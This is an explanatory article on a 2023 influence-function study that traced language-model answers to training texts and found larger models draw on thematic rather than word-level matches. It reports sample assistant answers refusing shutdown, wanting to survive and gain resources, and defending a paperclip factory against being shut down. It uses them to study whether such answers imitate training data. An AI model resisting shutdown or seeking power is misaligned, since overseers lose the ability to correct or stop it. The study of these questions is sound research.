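# Training-data attribution evidence that larger language models generalise more abstractly, and what it implies for proxy goals

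## What it means for a training text to influence a model's answer

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much individual training texts contributed to a machine-learning model's output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied one such method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The texts with the greatest estimated effect on an answer mostly shared words or short phrases with it in the smallest model, but tended to share its theme in the largest, sometimes even when they were in a different language.

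The finding bears on the open question of which goals a model learns from training. Developers reward or demonstrate behaviour in the hope that the model will learn to pursue the goal they intend, but other goals can fit the same training signal. A model trained on human ratings might come to pursue approval for its own sake, since seeking approval can earn high ratings just as good work does. Such a goal is called a proxy goal. Approval is an abstract property with no fixed wording, so a model that generalises abstractly might be more likely to adopt it as a goal. But the intended goal is usually abstract too, and the same ability might help the model learn that one instead. How far the attribution evidence can help settle this depends on what the method measures.

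### Loss, gradients and the two stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training texts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the text. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

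The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the texts in that step.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a large general corpus. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples or ratings to turn the general text predictor into, for example, a helpful assistant. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, although many of the answers they set out to explain came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant. Their results therefore concern how an answer entered the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another. This seriously limits what the results can show about goals. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization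 through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said that if language models ever started scheming against people, the cause would probably be an unintended consequence of fine-tuning.

### Influence as a counterfactual

A training text influences a model's answer to the extent that the answer would change if the text were removed from the training set or if another copy were added. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model on the altered data, and testing every text in a corpus of millions would take millions of training runs. An influence function is a formula that estimates the change from the finished model, without retraining. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find out whether single data points had an outsized effect on their results, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique into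 machine learning.

To specify the answer they want to explain, Grosse and colleagues use a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. In one query, the prompt asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and in the completion the assistant declines and says it wants to go on existing. The quantity to be explained, *f*, is the log probability the model assigns to the completion given the prompt. The probability of the prompt itself is not included, so the prompt affects *f* only as context.

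The derivation starts by turning the presence of a text into a dial. Let *N* be the number of training texts, *L* the loss on a single text, *J* the average loss over all *N* of them, θ the parameters and *z* the text under study. Give *z* an additional weight ε in the training objective:

$$\theta^{*}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\bigl[\,J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\,\bigr]$$

The response function gives the parameters that training would produce for each value of ε. At ε = 0, these are the existing model's parameters. Setting ε to 1/*N* corresponds to adding one copy of *z*, and setting it to −1/*N* corresponds to removing one. Because ε can vary smoothly, calculus can be used to find how fast the parameters change as ε moves away from zero.

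At a minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition gives an equation for the movement of the parameters, whose solution is

$$\frac{d\theta^{*}}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{*})$$

Here *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. The influence function is a first-order approximation that replaces the response function with a straight line of this slope and takes the line's value at ε = 1/*N*. The chain rule converts the shift in parameters into a shift in *f*.

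Real networks need one repair. Their Hessian may have no inverse, or may have negative curvature in some directions, so researchers replace it with a better-behaved relative, the Gauss–Newton matrix *G*, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The addition of λ is known as damping. With both changes in place, the estimated effect of one more copy of *z* is

$$\text{influence}(z)\approx\frac{1}{N}\;\nabla f^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\bigl(-\nabla L(z)\bigr)$$

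The last factor, the negative gradient of the loss on *z*, is the direction in which a training step on *z* would push the parameters. The middle factor shrinks that push where curvature is high and enlarges it where curvature is low. Multiplying the adjusted push by the first factor, the query gradient, measures how much the push raises the log-probability of the completion.

Scores are thus changes in log-probability. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the text would make the completion *e* (about 2.7) times as probable, raising a probability of one in a million, for example, to 2.7 in a million. Grosse and colleagues rarely found scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise in probability of about 10 per cent. They plotted the score distributions of eight queries for the 52-billion-parameter model, and no text scored above 1 for any of them. They conclude that the completions drew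 on many texts together rather than on one text or a handful.

A token that the finished model predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so the formula gives a text almost no influence through that token, even if the model learned to predict it from that text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a factor of one minus the token's probability in the gradient of the usual loss. At a probability of 0.99, that factor is 0.01.

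### A two-parameter example

The curvature term has the largest effect in the formula, as a model with just two parameters can show. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), so raising either parameter makes the completion more probable at the same rate. Suppose also that the damped curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 0.2 along the second, with no interaction between them. Text A pushes the parameters by (3, 0) and text B by (0, 0.3). This example omits the common factor 1/*N*, which does not affect the ranking.

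| | Push | Plain dot product with the query gradient | Curvature-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 0) | 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3 | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 |
| Text B | (0, 0.3) | 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 |

The plain dot product, which ignores curvature, ranks A first by a factor of ten, but the curvature-weighted score ranks B first by a factor of five.

Koh and Liang describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other training points. In the example, the model's performance on many other texts depends on the first parameter. Text A pushes hard on that parameter, but any movement makes the model worse on those texts, and further training would undo most of the change. Performance on few texts depends on the second parameter, so even B's weak push moves it a long way.

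Koh and Liang show the effect on real data with a simple classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens, using an image of a seven as the test case. Without the curvature term, every training image of a seven counted as helpful and every image of a one as harmful. With the term, many sevens counted as harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image and they made it less confident that the test image was a seven.

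The two-parameter example shows that curvature can reverse a ranking, but not that it favours themes over words. The arithmetic would be the same if text A shared a theme with the query and text B repeated its phrases. A comparison that Grosse and colleagues ran on the 810-million-parameter model even suggests the opposite, at least in that model. The top texts by curvature-weighted score had clear word overlap with the query, whereas the top texts by plain dot product had no noticeable relation to it.

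### Making the curvature affordable: EK-FAC

Nobody can compute the curvature term exactly for a large language model. The matrix has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by using iterative methods, which approximate the answer in steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate result can take thousands of steps, and the procedure has to start again for every query. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

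Grosse and colleagues replaced the very large matrix with an approximation that is small enough to store and easy to invert, called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). George, Laurent and colleagues originally devised EK-FAC to train neural networks faster, in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018).

A neural network is a stack of layers. EK-FAC first ignores all interactions between parameters in different layers, so that each layer has its own, much smaller curvature matrix. Grosse and colleagues also restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, as fixed, and they acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence.

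A single layer's matrix is still far too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. At any one position in a text, the gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the input's activity multiplied by an error signal at the output. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC builds on, assumes that activities and error signals vary independently. It then needs only two small covariance matrices, one for how the inputs vary together (1 million entries in this example) and one for how the error signals do (16 million). Inverting the two separately is equivalent to inverting the full-size matrix they jointly represent.

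The third step computes the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Eigenvectors are directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Pairing each input direction with each output direction gives a new set of axes for the layer's weights, 4 million in the example. The approximate curvature along each axis is a single number, an eigenvalue, so the calculation is the same as in the two-parameter example but with more parameters.

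EK-FAC is named for its correction to K-FAC's curvature estimates. Because K-FAC assumes independence, it estimates the curvature along each combined axis by multiplying an eigenvalue from one small matrix by an eigenvalue from the other. EK-FAC keeps the same axes but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC's matrix is always at least as close to the true layer matrix as K-FAC's, by the usual measure of squared differences. They also caution that a closer matrix does not guarantee a more accurate result once it is inverted and applied to a gradient.

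The gradient for a training text is a sum over its tokens, whose contributions line up in some directions and are close to independent in others. Grosse and colleagues suggest that contributions probably line up across a long text in directions related to its overall topic, but mostly do not in directions related to grammar. If so, a method that treated all tokens as independent would understate the curvature along topic directions, and so overstate the influence of texts that share only a topic with the query. EK-FAC as they apply it assumes independence when it fixes the axes, but then refits the eigenvalues with the exact summed gradients. This is only a partial safeguard, because refitting cannot correct poorly chosen axes.

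The last step, damping, adds λ to every eigenvalue so that directions with almost no measured curvature don't dominate the score. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. With that choice, the formula amplifies a push along a completely flat direction only eleven times as strongly as a push along a direction of average curvature. The choice of λ affects the scores. If half of the damped curvature of 0.2 in the two-parameter example came from damping, removing the damping would double text B's score from 1.5 to 3.

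Fitting all this takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once per model. Each new query then needs only some matrix multiplications. The method is still in common use. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, uses it as a practical compromise between compute and accuracy. Opinions differ on how much the eigenvalue correction adds. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from it with much smaller models and compressed gradients, and used plain K-FAC.

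Because layers are treated separately, the total score is a sum over layers and, within each layer, over the tokens of the training text, so researchers can see which parts of the text and the network it comes from. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading too much into single tokens, because the gradient at one position carries information from the whole text.

### Searching the corpus

Once the curvature is dealt with, the bottleneck is the training texts, because scoring requires a gradient for every candidate. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat the computation for each query. They tried two ways around the problem.

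One method was to filter the corpus beforehand with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard search-engine technique. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so a shared "paperclips" counts far more than a shared "the". The researchers kept the 10,000 best-matching texts for each query and computed influence only for those.

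Such a filter limits what the study can find. A text may be related to the query abstractly, through theme, procedure or meaning rather than wording, but share too few words with it to reach the influence calculation. A Korean text on the same theme as an English query would almost certainly be excluded. The texts that pass the filter are still ranked by influence, and thematic matches can rank highly. For the shutdown query, the filtered text ranked highest for the largest model was a comic dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person. But if large models do rely more on themes than small ones, filtering by words will tend to hide the difference. In his talk, Grosse called the approach "unworkable" because of the bias it introduced.

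The alternative, query batching, scans unfiltered text for many queries at once. This works because a training text's gradient does not depend on the query. The researchers first compute the query side of the formula for each query, which is the query gradient times the inverse damped curvature, and keep the results in memory. They then go through the corpus, computing each text's gradient once and multiplying it with every stored query. Each stored query would normally take up as much space as the model's weights. Grosse and colleagues compress it by replacing each layer's matrix with a rank-32 approximation, a sum of 32 rank-one matrices, and they found that this made a negligible difference to the scores. According to Grosse, about 50 queries could share a scan.

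The researchers could not scan the full corpus, so they had to decide how much text was enough. From a first sample of about 5 million unfiltered texts, they estimated the distribution of the highest scores. They then calculated how many unfiltered texts they would have to scan to find ten that scored as high as the top ten from the word-filtered set. For most queries, the answer was about 5 million. For the main results, they scanned at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens in all.

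An influential sequence in this study is therefore a training text that scored among the highest in a sample for a given query. Grosse and colleagues say they probably missed texts with more influence than the ones they show. When nearly all of a text's influence came from a handful of tokens, the text often looked irrelevant to the query. They marked such texts as spurious and set them aside, without knowing whether the high scores came from an error in the method or a real effect.

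### Why the score is a local quantity

The derivation above assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks, because many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training long before the loss settles. Influence functions predict the result of retraining well for simple models that meet the assumptions, but several research groups found that they often predict it poorly for neural networks.

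In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) identified five sources of the mismatch between influence estimates and the results of retraining. Retraining from random initial parameters can give a different result from retraining that starts at the finished model. Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the current parameters, which ordinary retraining does not have. If training stopped early, retraining also improves the model in ways unrelated to the text in question. The remaining two sources are approximation errors, one from replacing the true response function with a straight line and the other from inverting the curvature matrix inexactly. In every neural network they tested, these two errors were small next to the other three, so the formula was accurately approximating something other than the result of retraining.

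They named it the proximal Bregman response function. Write θˢ for the parameters at which training actually stopped. The function gives the solution to a modified training problem:

$$\theta^{s}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^{s})+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^{2}$$

The middle term is the additional weight on text *z*, as before. The other two keep the model close to its current state. *D*, the Bregman divergence, is the change in loss on a training example minus the change that a straight-line extrapolation would predict. It is zero when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. For language models, keeping it low amounts to training the model to reproduce its own current predictions. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. The existing model is an exact solution at ε = 0,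 whether or not its training had finished, so the derivation does not need the unrealistic assumptions. The slope at ε = 0 is −(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), which is the formula already in use. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also states in its appendix that the damped formula is the exact influence on a different object.

Bae and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and correlated the estimated change in test loss with the change they obtained by three other methods. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

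| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals per network, the individual figures are rough, but the last column differs from the other two by too much to be noise. Agreement was somewhat weaker when only the ranking of the examples was compared, and fell to 0.52 for LeNet. This matters because attribution studies mostly look at the top of a ranked list. Bae and colleagues also trained a small two-layer language model, where unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch with retraining.

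Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function. On small regression and image tasks, and on the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched this function about as well as the slower iterative method, and both matched it better than the plain dot product. The researchers did not run this check on the three larger models. They also acknowledge that they did not examine how well the function captures the aspects of training that people ultimately want to understand.

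The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) compares influence functions to a little fine-tuning near the final parameters rather than training from the beginning. A high score therefore means that training the finished model slightly more on the text, with everything else nearly fixed, would make the completion more probable. It does not mean that the model would have lacked the answer without the text. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new internal circuits. A text that helped cause such a change early on could have a score near zero at the end.

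Unrolled differentiation tries to recover more of the training history by following a text's effect through the sequence of training steps. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, report that it tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but takes more computation. They also give a newer justification for influence functions. Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random, so it makes more sense to ask how a text shifts the range of models that training might produce. Under certain conditions, and with long enough training, influence functions approximate that shift, even if the training loss has no single lowest point. This gives some reason to think that the scores reflect training as well as one finished model, though it is a mathematical result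 about a limit and not a test on large language models.

The local reading is still the safer one for comparing small and large models. Suppose that texts about survival top the list for the shutdown query in a large model. This means that, with the model's parameters as they are, a little more training on a desert survival story would make an AI's refusal to be shut down more probable. The scores don't show when the parameters came to have this property or which texts produced it.

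## Shared words in small models, shared themes in large ones

The claim that larger language models generalise more abstractly comes mainly from a 2023 comparison by Grosse and colleagues. They used influence functions to estimate which training texts most affected how four models of different sizes responded to the same queries. Even the largest of these models was far smaller than the leading models of the time. The method is also in doubt, because *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it performed poorly in most of its tests.

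### The models and the queries

The four models had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic built them for research, and they are not the models used in its commercial assistant, Claude. The main results come from scans of at least 10 million unfiltered pretraining texts.

The researchers print 29 queries. Seven complete a simple fact, such as that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, and six complete a famous quotation. The rest include arithmetic problems, code, translations, and questions to an AI assistant about its goals or its plans for making paperclips.

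Eleven of the 29 are written as conversations with an assistant. The answers came from an early fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models in the comparison, so the method traces influences on answers that none of the four wrote. Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant itself, because the patterns change so much with size. The mismatch is greatest for the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters and would probably not produce a correct step-by-step solution to a word problem on its own. The texts at the top of its list would make that solution slightly more likely, but they don't show how the model would normally answer.

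### The smallest and largest models compared

The shutdown query, in which the assistant says it would "prefer to continue existing", is the best documented, because the researchers print the top ten texts for both the smallest and the largest model. In the 810-million-parameter model, all top 20 texts share a short run of words with the query but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. They include a history of the Anglican church in America after the Revolution, a news report about an Israeli coalition that has no right to "continue existing", and spam comments about cannabis oil, one of which contains the words "as long as".

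The top-ranked training text for the 52-billion-parameter model is a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, tells the departing crew that it is sorry they cannot stay. The next is about a man close to death in a desert. Texts further down the list include a script of stock chatbot replies to questions about whether it has feelings, a story about a home assistant that locks its owner in for his own good, and a passage on why the law cannot force anyone to donate bone marrow. These texts concern survival, consent or talking machines, and most share few words with the query.

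The large model's list contains many more thematic matches than the small model's, but it still includes some surface matches. In one of its ten texts, an alien considers whether to let humanity "continue existing", which matches the query in both wording and theme. A blog post about terrorism contains the phrase "dependence on the continuation of", which is very close to a phrase in the query, but the post has no other obvious link to it. Two more texts, a dialogue between geometric figures and a story about a truck dealer, have no clear connection to the query.

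In the trade query, a user suggests that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns getting their way. The assistant rejects the idea, partly because it would encourage a race to the bottom. The text printed for the smallest model is an online comment about parody and information overload that contains the phrase "race to the bottom". The text for the largest model is an article on how to design an AI's objectives so that it does no damage while it explores, with a cleaning robot as the example. The article is about the same general problem as the query, though it does not discuss anything like the proposed trade.

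The query about the Canadian prime minister gives the clearest contrast, because the paper describes the top 50 texts for each model rather than just a few. The user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, and asks for false answers. The assistant replies that the prime minister is Justin Bieber, whose achievements include making Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, all of the top 50 texts contain keywords from the answer, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", but have no deeper connection to it. For the largest, the top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles, and parodies of public figures and cartoon characters. The example printed in the paper is a comic account of Scottish island districts setting up borders against one another after Brexit. It is the same kind of joke as the assistant's answer, though it has nothing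 to do with Canada or pop music.

Two other queries test whether the models draw on texts that share a procedure. In the first, a girl sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out the total. The training text shown for the smallest model is a legal document about a lift accident, in which the clips are metal fasteners. The one shown for the largest model adds up how many friends each of four girls has and calculates the average. For the smallest model, the researchers skipped five higher-ranked texts that only repeated tokens such as "add". For the largest, they printed the second-ranked text; the first was a worked trigonometry problem.

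The second procedure is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. The researchers replaced the informative variable names in a Python program with single letters to remove surface clues. The prompt ends just after the program compares the middle item with the target, and the completion begins by moving the lower end of the search range up past the middle. The influential text for the smallest model repeats the letters A, B and C. One for the largest model is a binary search in Java that uses ordinary names such as "left", "right" and "mid" and takes the same step after the same comparison. It ranks third, below a Python testing program and a sorting routine, so the large model's list also includes texts that don't match the algorithm. The small model's top 100 also contains real code, but that code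 is less related to the query.

The paperclips query asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips, in the manner of a superintelligent agent with a single goal. It alludes to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips threatens everyone. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The smallest model's top text is mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The largest model's top five include a review of a computer game based on the thought experiment, an article on machines that might conceal their abilities, and an essay on why almost any goal would give an AI a reason to gain power. The other two, on whether people live in a computer simulation and on the abolition of suffering, come from the same kind of futurist writing as the thought experiment but do not discuss it.

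In a similar query, the assistant says that its goal is to become superintelligent, acquire resources, survive, and defend itself. The smallest model's text is about the computer game Minecraft, where players also gather resources and defend themselves. The largest model's text is an article arguing that a robot ordered to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch. The Minecraft text shares aims as well as words with the query, but the largest model's text is about an AI with those aims.

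### Where the contrast is weaker

Simple factual queries do not show the same contrast. One query completes the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index. The text shown for the smallest model is a textbook passage describing the index as the most common measure of inflation, and the text shown for the largest is a set of study notes with the same information. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 texts for simple factual queries often contain the information needed to complete the statement, at every model size.

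This exception is not surprising, because a text that states the fact will usually use the same words as the query. A model that relies on shared words and one that relies on meaning will therefore often draw on the same texts. Only queries whose theme can easily appear in other words, such as a parody or a refusal to die, can separate the two. The trend is clearest in those queries. That does not make it less real, but the size of the contrast in these examples does not measure how much the models differ on typical text.

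The researchers also hired crowdworkers to summarise the top six texts for seven queries in three of the models, leaving out the 22-billion-parameter one. The tables of summaries include texts that the main results set aside as spurious, and show more exceptions. In one query, a user asks where a bullet would go without gravity or air resistance. All six texts for the smallest model are about physics or flying bullets, and one contains the user's question almost word for word. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's texts include an explanation of Bitcoin and two descriptions of rowing machines. The largest model's texts are mostly about Newton's laws and related physics, but one is about photographers, possibly because they also take "shots".

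The query that names George Washington as the first president of the United States goes against the trend. Four of the smallest model's six texts mention Washington, but only two of the largest model's do. The largest model's top text is about the television series *Doctor Who*, and the only link the crowdworker found was that both texts mention a "first" of something. The tables for binary search do support the trend. All six texts for the largest model are code, while those for the smallest include an advertisement-like text on erectile dysfunction and a description of festivals in Azerbaijan.

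The tables suggest that the change with size is not smooth, since in these examples the middle-sized model, with 6.4 billion parameters, is not halfway between the other two. For the inflation query, its second text is a set of scientific reports on the inflation of lava flows, a looser match than anything in the smallest model's top six. For the trade query, its list includes an article on commercial uses of AI, but also one on herpes viruses and a review of a baby monitor.

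The crowdworkers found most of the top texts relevant to their queries, but this is weak support. They had been told that the texts might have influenced a chatbot and that some connections could be subtle, which would encourage them to find links. One worker, for example, suggested that the smallest model had associated the dollar signs in some web code with the dollars in a maths problem about babysitting pay.

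### Why the scores fall with size

The scores of the printed texts are lower in the largest model for every query where the researchers give both.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Canadian prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 | 27 |
| Paperclips | 0.910 | 0.075 | 12 |
| Binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 | 10 |
| Trade | 0.681 | 0.126 | 5 |
| Clips arithmetic | 0.411 | 0.081 | 5 |
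| Superintelligence | 0.229 | 0.088 | 3 |
| Inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2 |

One explanation that fits well with more abstract generalisation is that a large model can learn the same thing from many differently worded texts, so each text matters less. A small model that depends on a rare word such as "Nickelback" has fewer texts to learn it from, so each matters more. The ratio is largest for the query with the most unusual words and smallest for the plain fact, as this explanation would predict, but seven queries are too few to establish a pattern.

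Other explanations don't involve abstraction. A larger model usually already gives a sensible completion a higher probability, which leaves less room for improvement. Suppose the log-probability of a completion is −100 in the small model and −50 in the large one. A training text that moved it 1 per cent closer to zero in both models would score 1 in the small model and 0.5 in the large one. A larger model also predicts the training texts better, so their gradients tend to be smaller.

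The calculation also differs between models. The damping constant depends on the average curvature in each layer, which varies from model to model. To save memory in the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers also split each layer's two covariance matrices into blocks and ignored the interactions between the blocks. Similar splits on the smallest model slightly reduced agreement with the full calculation. The accuracy check covered only the smallest model, so it is unknown whether the same score means the same thing at both sizes.

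Some of the small model's scores are too high to take literally. For the query about babysitting pay, a text about a German politician scored 9.924. On the usual interpretation, one more copy of that text would make the completion about 20,000 times as probable. Linear estimates have no upper limit, and a score this high is more likely to be an error than a real effect.

For these reasons, the ratios in the table are not good evidence that large models rely less on individual texts. The rankings are the evidence for the trend. A difference in the calculation that multiplied every score in one model by the same factor would not change the order of that model's texts. Differences in damping or in the curvature approximation can change the order, but they would have to do so in a very particular way to replace texts about Nickelback with political satire.

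### How many texts contribute to an answer

*Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's short summary of the study, reports that a model's answers seem to fall somewhere between splicing together a handful of training texts and drawing on millions.

To measure the spread of influence, Grosse and colleagues took the top 500 scores from a scan of about 5 million texts and tried to fit several standard statistical distributions to them. A power law fitted best for most queries. In a power law, the share of texts with a score above *x* falls as a fixed power of *x*:

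$$P(\text{score}>x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

Here *x*<sub>min</sub> is the score at which the tail begins, and a smaller α makes very high scores more common. The researchers print the exponent as −α, but the properties they describe require the version given here. For the shutdown query in the largest model, α is 2.28, so texts with at least ten times a given score in the tail are only about 19 times rarer than texts with at least that score. With a bell curve, the factor would be far larger.

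When α is below 3, as it is for this query and two others, the distribution has an infinite standard deviation, so longer scans keep finding much higher scores. If the same law held over the rest of the corpus, the top score in a scan ten times as long would typically be about six times as high. The "most influential" text in the study is therefore only the most influential one in the sample, and a longer scan could easily find a more influential one.

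The power law is only a rough description. A standard test of fit rejected it for two of the eight queries, and a third was at the threshold. One of the two was the query about the composition of water, which is also one of the three queries with an apparently infinite standard deviation.

The researchers also added up the positive scores for each query in the 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 per cent of texts supplied between 12 and 52 per cent of the total, depending on the query, compared with 1 per cent if all texts had equal influence. Influence is very uneven, but 1 per cent of a scan of 10 million texts is still 100,000 texts. At the lower end of the range, most of the positive influence came from the other 99 per cent.

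Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure. Many texts may raise or lower the probability slightly at random, and these effects would largely cancel out. Summing only the positive scores leaves out the decreases, which inflates the share of the ordinary texts. The researchers therefore suspect that influence is more concentrated than it appears in these figures.

### Checking for memorised text

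A model might also answer by copying a particular training text. The researchers looked for this in many of the assistant's answers, mainly by searching the word-filtered texts. The filter's bias isn't a problem here, because even a loosely copied passage would share many words with its source. Apart from famous quotations and similar passages chosen to test memorisation, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or a paragraph's sequence of ideas. They also found that no single text dominated the scores.

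A negative result like this is informative only if the method can detect copying, so the researchers also ran six queries that complete famous passages, among them the Gettysburg Address, a speech from *Hamlet* and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. This time they scanned unfiltered text. The most influential texts always contained the exact passage, and near-identical passages filled the top 100 in every model they examined. Even here, influence came from many copies of a quotation rather than one dominant source.

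The check is convincing for word-for-word copying but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not cover subtler forms of memorisation, because a famous quotation is the easiest case to detect. It also shows that large models, even as they generalise more abstractly, still draw on surface matches when the answer is fixed wording.

An exact match can also have a low score. In the largest model, the top text for the *Anna Karenina* query contains the whole sentence but scores only 0.009, while the top text for the Gettysburg Address query, also an exact match, scores 0.452. The *Anna Karenina* completion is only nine words long, so there is less log-probability to gain, and the model may already have predicted it with near certainty. The article on AI objectives scored 0.126 for the trade query, though its connection to the query is only thematic. Comparing scores across queries is therefore no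 better a way to measure closeness than comparing them across models.

### Thematic matches in the middle layers

The researchers took the 500 most influential texts for each of 50 queries in the largest model and divided the model's layers into nine blocks to see where the influence came from. On average, each block contributed about the same amount.

For individual queries, influence was spread much less evenly across the layers. For simple facts and memorised quotations, most of it came from the upper layers, which are closest to the model's output. For arithmetic, code and translation, it came mostly from the middle layers. For the role-playing queries, such as the one about paperclips, it also came mostly from the middle layers, with some from the lower and upper ones.

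The researchers also took the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for a query in the largest model and ranked them again three times, counting only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, the top texts for the lower and upper layers both contain the words "Consumer Price Index". The top text for the middle layers describes a range of economic indicators, including the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, without using that phrase.

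The researchers found that the middle layers tend to give the most abstract matches, while the upper and lower layers give matches with more overlap in wording. For the superintelligence query, the middle layers give the article about the coffee-fetching robot. The upper layers give a management text about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive", a phrase from the assistant's answer. The lower layers give a text about fake videos and an AI that turns on the regime it serves. That text is also about dangerous AI, so the example does not fit the pattern perfectly.

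A plausible explanation is that the lower layers work closely with the words coming in and the upper layers with the words going out. The middle layers are further from both, so they can represent content in a way that depends less on wording. If so, the largest model has more than one level of abstraction, and the same training text can change how it handles a phrase in some layers and a theme in others.

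The layer pattern alone does not explain the difference between small and large models. In the smallest model, the paperclips and shutdown queries also drew much of their influence from the middle layers, but the most influential texts were still surface matches. The middle layers of a small model seem to process text less abstractly than those of a large one. For arithmetic and code, the smallest model had no clear layer pattern, which the researchers attributed to its weaker grasp of those subjects.

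To save computation, many earlier studies calculated influence only for the last layer. In a model like Anthropic's largest, this would favour texts with shared wording and miss much of the thematic influence. Two studies could therefore disagree about how abstractly a model generalises simply because they looked at different layers.

### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues used the shutdown, paperclips and superintelligence queries to investigate why an assistant would say it wants to survive or gain power. At one extreme, the model might stitch together phrases from its training texts without regard to their meaning. At the other, it might represent an agent in detail and work out what it should do to reach its goals. The model would then mention survival because an agent that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. Between these extremes, the model might have learned how certain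 characters tend to behave without learning why.

The researchers favour the explanation that the model imitates its training data at a high level of abstraction. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, which counts against the model simply stitching existing sentences together. In the largest model, most of the top texts for the shutdown query were science fiction about humanlike machines, which often had a desire for self-preservation. The researchers describe the top texts for the other two queries as almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI, although at most three of the five they print for the paperclips query fit that description. A model trained on such texts could write the answers by following their pattern. The text about the man in the desert suggests that the pattern extends beyond machines, since a human's struggle to survive made an AI's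 refusal more probable.

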